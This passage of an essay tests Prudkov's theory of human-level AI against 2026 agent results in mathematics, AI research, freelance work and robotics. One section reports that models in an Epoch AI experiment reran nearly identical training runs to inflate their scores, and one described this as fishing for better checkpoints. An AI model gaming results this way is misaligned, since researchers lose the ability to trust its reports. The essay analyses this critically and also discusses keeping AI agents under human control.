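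Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release. Even so, the researchers learned from the rumour that the problem might be within reach, which helps in choosing a goal.

The agents' work fits the search model, since their goal came from outside and they made many attempts to find a means. It also shows that combinatorial explosion doesn't make such a search hopeless. A proof of only 100 steps, with ten options at each, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (1.3 × 10¹¹) while working on the problem, so they can have explored only a minute fraction of the possibilities. Their training and the results they shared must have guided them towards promising ones.

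But the proof is poor evidence about how people think. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens is nearly 100 billion words. Someone talking at 150 words a minute would need more than 1,200 years to say them. Mathematicians clearly don't consider that much material when they solve hard problems.

A proof also has a definite test of success. In Simon's terms, checking a proof is about as well structured as a problem can be, although finding one is not. Many human goals have no such test, so agents might solve a Millennium problem and still do badly at those goals.

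### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a way of training language models. Human researchers had recently published one, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had been exposed to the paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to find a new method that would beat a strong existing one.

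Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and the improvement seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models also reported misleading results. They repeated almost identical training runs, so that a useless method would sometimes look good by chance. Their reasoning showed they recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Prudkov's theory doesn't predict this kind of failure. He says language models can't correct their errors, but these models recognised the problem and carried on.

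The models' reliance on familiar methods is easier to connect with the search model, since people planning dinner also think first of dishes that have worked before. But a lack of new ideas wasn't the models' only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still didn't fully match the human paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data.

The comparison also somewhat favors humans, because Epoch AI compared the models with a human method that had already succeeded, and many human attempts to invent training methods presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same task and the same 3,000 hours.

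An earlier experiment gave agents even less definite goals. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents six days to answer the main questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. They rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but quickly abandoned them because the data were poor or artificial. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

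The agents' reviews found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats rather than trying a different approach. This is the best evidence for a weaker version of Prudkov's claim. Language-model agents can often detect an error in a step, but they have been much worse at deciding that a whole line of work is a mistake and going back to the larger question.

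Newer agents do better on shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate at the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

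People still make most of the larger choices. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. But this is changing too. Infobae reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

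### Paid work and laundry

Freelance work covers a wider range of goals than research. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is still a minority of projects, but any fixed ceiling on language-model agents would have to be well above the level they had reached when Prudkov published his argument.

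Physical tasks fit his argument better. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. It played a toy piano without a mistake, and all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. In a separate trial, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the testers had told them it was fragile.

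Most people find loading a washing machine much easier than higher mathematics, so these agents don't match people at every task. But the failures may come from how the models control the robot rather than how they form goals. The models presumably identified where the laundry should go but had trouble gripping it. In a different experiment with physical robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from five out of ten attempts to ten out of ten, with no change to the model. In an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

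### Whether human-level AI has to copy people

Even if agents fell short in every one of these tests, that wouldn't show they needed a human-like architecture, because they might only need more training or better tools. Where they succeed, as in mathematics, they do it in ways no person could. Deep Blue had already done this in chess. A defender of Prudkov could dismiss chess as a narrow game, but would find it harder to dismiss a system that takes on proofs, programming and freelance design.

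In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argues that how closely an AI should follow human thought depends on why it is being built. Only facts about human thought matter if the purpose is to test theories about it, but if the purpose is to make something useful, the quality of the result matters and designers may use any method. He calls evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" because it finds good solutions but seldom the best ones, and can't plan ahead. Each step in evolution has to be an advantage, while an engineer can add several parts that are useful only together.

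Yudkowsky also warns against casually leaving out parts of the human mind that look like peculiarities an AI could do without, such as face recognition. People who lose face recognition through brain damage may also lose other kinds of fine visual expertise, which suggests that both depend on the same machinery. A designer who left out face recognition might therefore lose other important visual abilities.

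Yudkowsky especially criticized attempts to derive all of intelligence from one simple principle, a habit he called physics envy. Prudkov's rule of minimal construction cost is a clear example. But Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. He thought the early failures of AI gave some reason to believe that building intelligence without senses was a bad approach, yet large language models later became remarkably general after learning, at first, from text alone with a fairly simple training rule. Designers evidently find it hard to tell in advance which features of the human mind they can leave out.

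One kind of AI has to resemble people to do its work. A system that helps a doctor weigh up a diagnosis must give reasons the doctor can recognise as good, so it needs to reason by human standards, at least on the surface. Train-scheduling software doesn't need to, because it only has to produce a timetable that works.

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021), the writer Dan Bruiger argues that organisms are agents because they continually rebuild and maintain themselves. Their survival depends on their surroundings, so what happens there matters to them. Food can reward a rat because the rat needs to eat, whereas reaching a goal makes no difference to a machine that needs nothing. On this view, when a guided missile seeks a target, the goal belongs to whoever fired the missile.

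Bruiger suspects that only a true agent could have fully general intelligence. If so, a machine that will carry out any goal but has none of its own may be impossible to build. The results of 2026 make Bruiger's suspicion less likely to be right. Language-model agents don't maintain themselves or depend on food, but they can work towards a very wide range of goals that people give them. A defender of Bruiger could reply that their intelligence is borrowed from the people who wrote the training text and set the tasks. That may be right about its origin, but it doesn't limit what the agents can do.

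His distinction between agents and tools also makes tools sound safer than they are, because a system can pursue the wrong goal even if nothing matters to it. Fable 5 had no survival at stake when it searched for lucky training runs, but it still pursued something other than what the researchers wanted.

### Three different aims

Projects that aim at human-level AI can have at least three aims: to match what people can do, to explain how people do it, or to build an agent that forms its own final goals. Prudkov treats these as one. He defines human-level AI by its performance, supports his design with evidence about how people think, and proposes an agent with no goals chosen by its designer.

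If a project aims to match human performance, its designers can take ideas from evidence about people, but they don't have to follow it. For example, people keep a long-term aim in mind while changing their plans, and agents do better when their harness helps them do the same. But designers have no reason to copy the volunteers who abandoned a profitable route because it began with a loss. The project succeeds if the system can do the work, including chores such as laundry, and it is badly framed if it insists on a human architecture before anyone has shown that the work requires one.

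A project meant to explain human thought has to take human evidence much more seriously, including evidence of mistakes. Van Opheusden and colleagues designed their model of four-in-a-row to sometimes overlook a winning line, because people do. A program that never overlooked one would play better but explain less about how people play. Prudkov is right to reject an AI system as a theory of human thought if it doesn't think as people do. Proofs alone would not make the Navier–Stokes agents a good theory of how mathematicians think. His own proposal has to meet the same standard, by predicting people's choices and errors better than a limited search does.

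Evidence about humans is most relevant to building an agent that forms its own final goals, because people are the clearest example of something that might do this. Designers could learn from how children acquire values from others, or how an interest outlasts the reward that started it. But the human case also shows that the results are hard to predict, since one child can end up caring about beetles and another with the same drives about pianos.

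Prudkov accepts much of this drawback. The designers of his agent generally couldn't read its goals from its changing structure, so its tutor would have to judge it by its responses. Its goal system would have several levels, with short-term goals forming first at the lowest level and longer-lasting ones later at higher levels.

He also explains why the tutor might not know when the agent had finished. The tutor could observe the agent's overall activity, λ, much as doctors record brain waves. In simplified form,

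λ = *c* × *H* × *K*

*H* is how much change the agent expects, given its goal, *K* is how much its surroundings are actually changing from its point of view, and *c* is a constant. If *c* is 1, λ is 0.5 both when *H* is 0.1 and *K* is 5 and when *H* is 5 and *K* is 0.1. In the first case, the agent expects almost no further change, so it has probably reached its goal. In the second, it is still waiting for something that hasn't happened. The tutor sees only λ, so it can't tell the two cases apart. For an agent with several levels, Prudkov suggests comparing the activity of one level with that of the next. This might show that the agent had reached a goal, but not what the goal was.

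Bruiger thinks engineers should build powerful tools that stay under human control rather than agents with purposes of their own. He points out that people who automate more and more work to extend their control could lose it if the automation comes to have its own purposes. He allows that someone might want an artificial agent as a companion or mentor, and that a will of its own could be part of the reason for wanting one. For most other work, users already have a goal and want help with it.

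An agent that takes its goals from users isn't fully predictable either, since it chooses its own means and may learn to want something its designers didn't intend. But the Epoch AI researchers could catch Fable 5 because they could compare its work with what they had asked it to do. If an agent had chosen its own final goal, they would have had no request to compare its work with.
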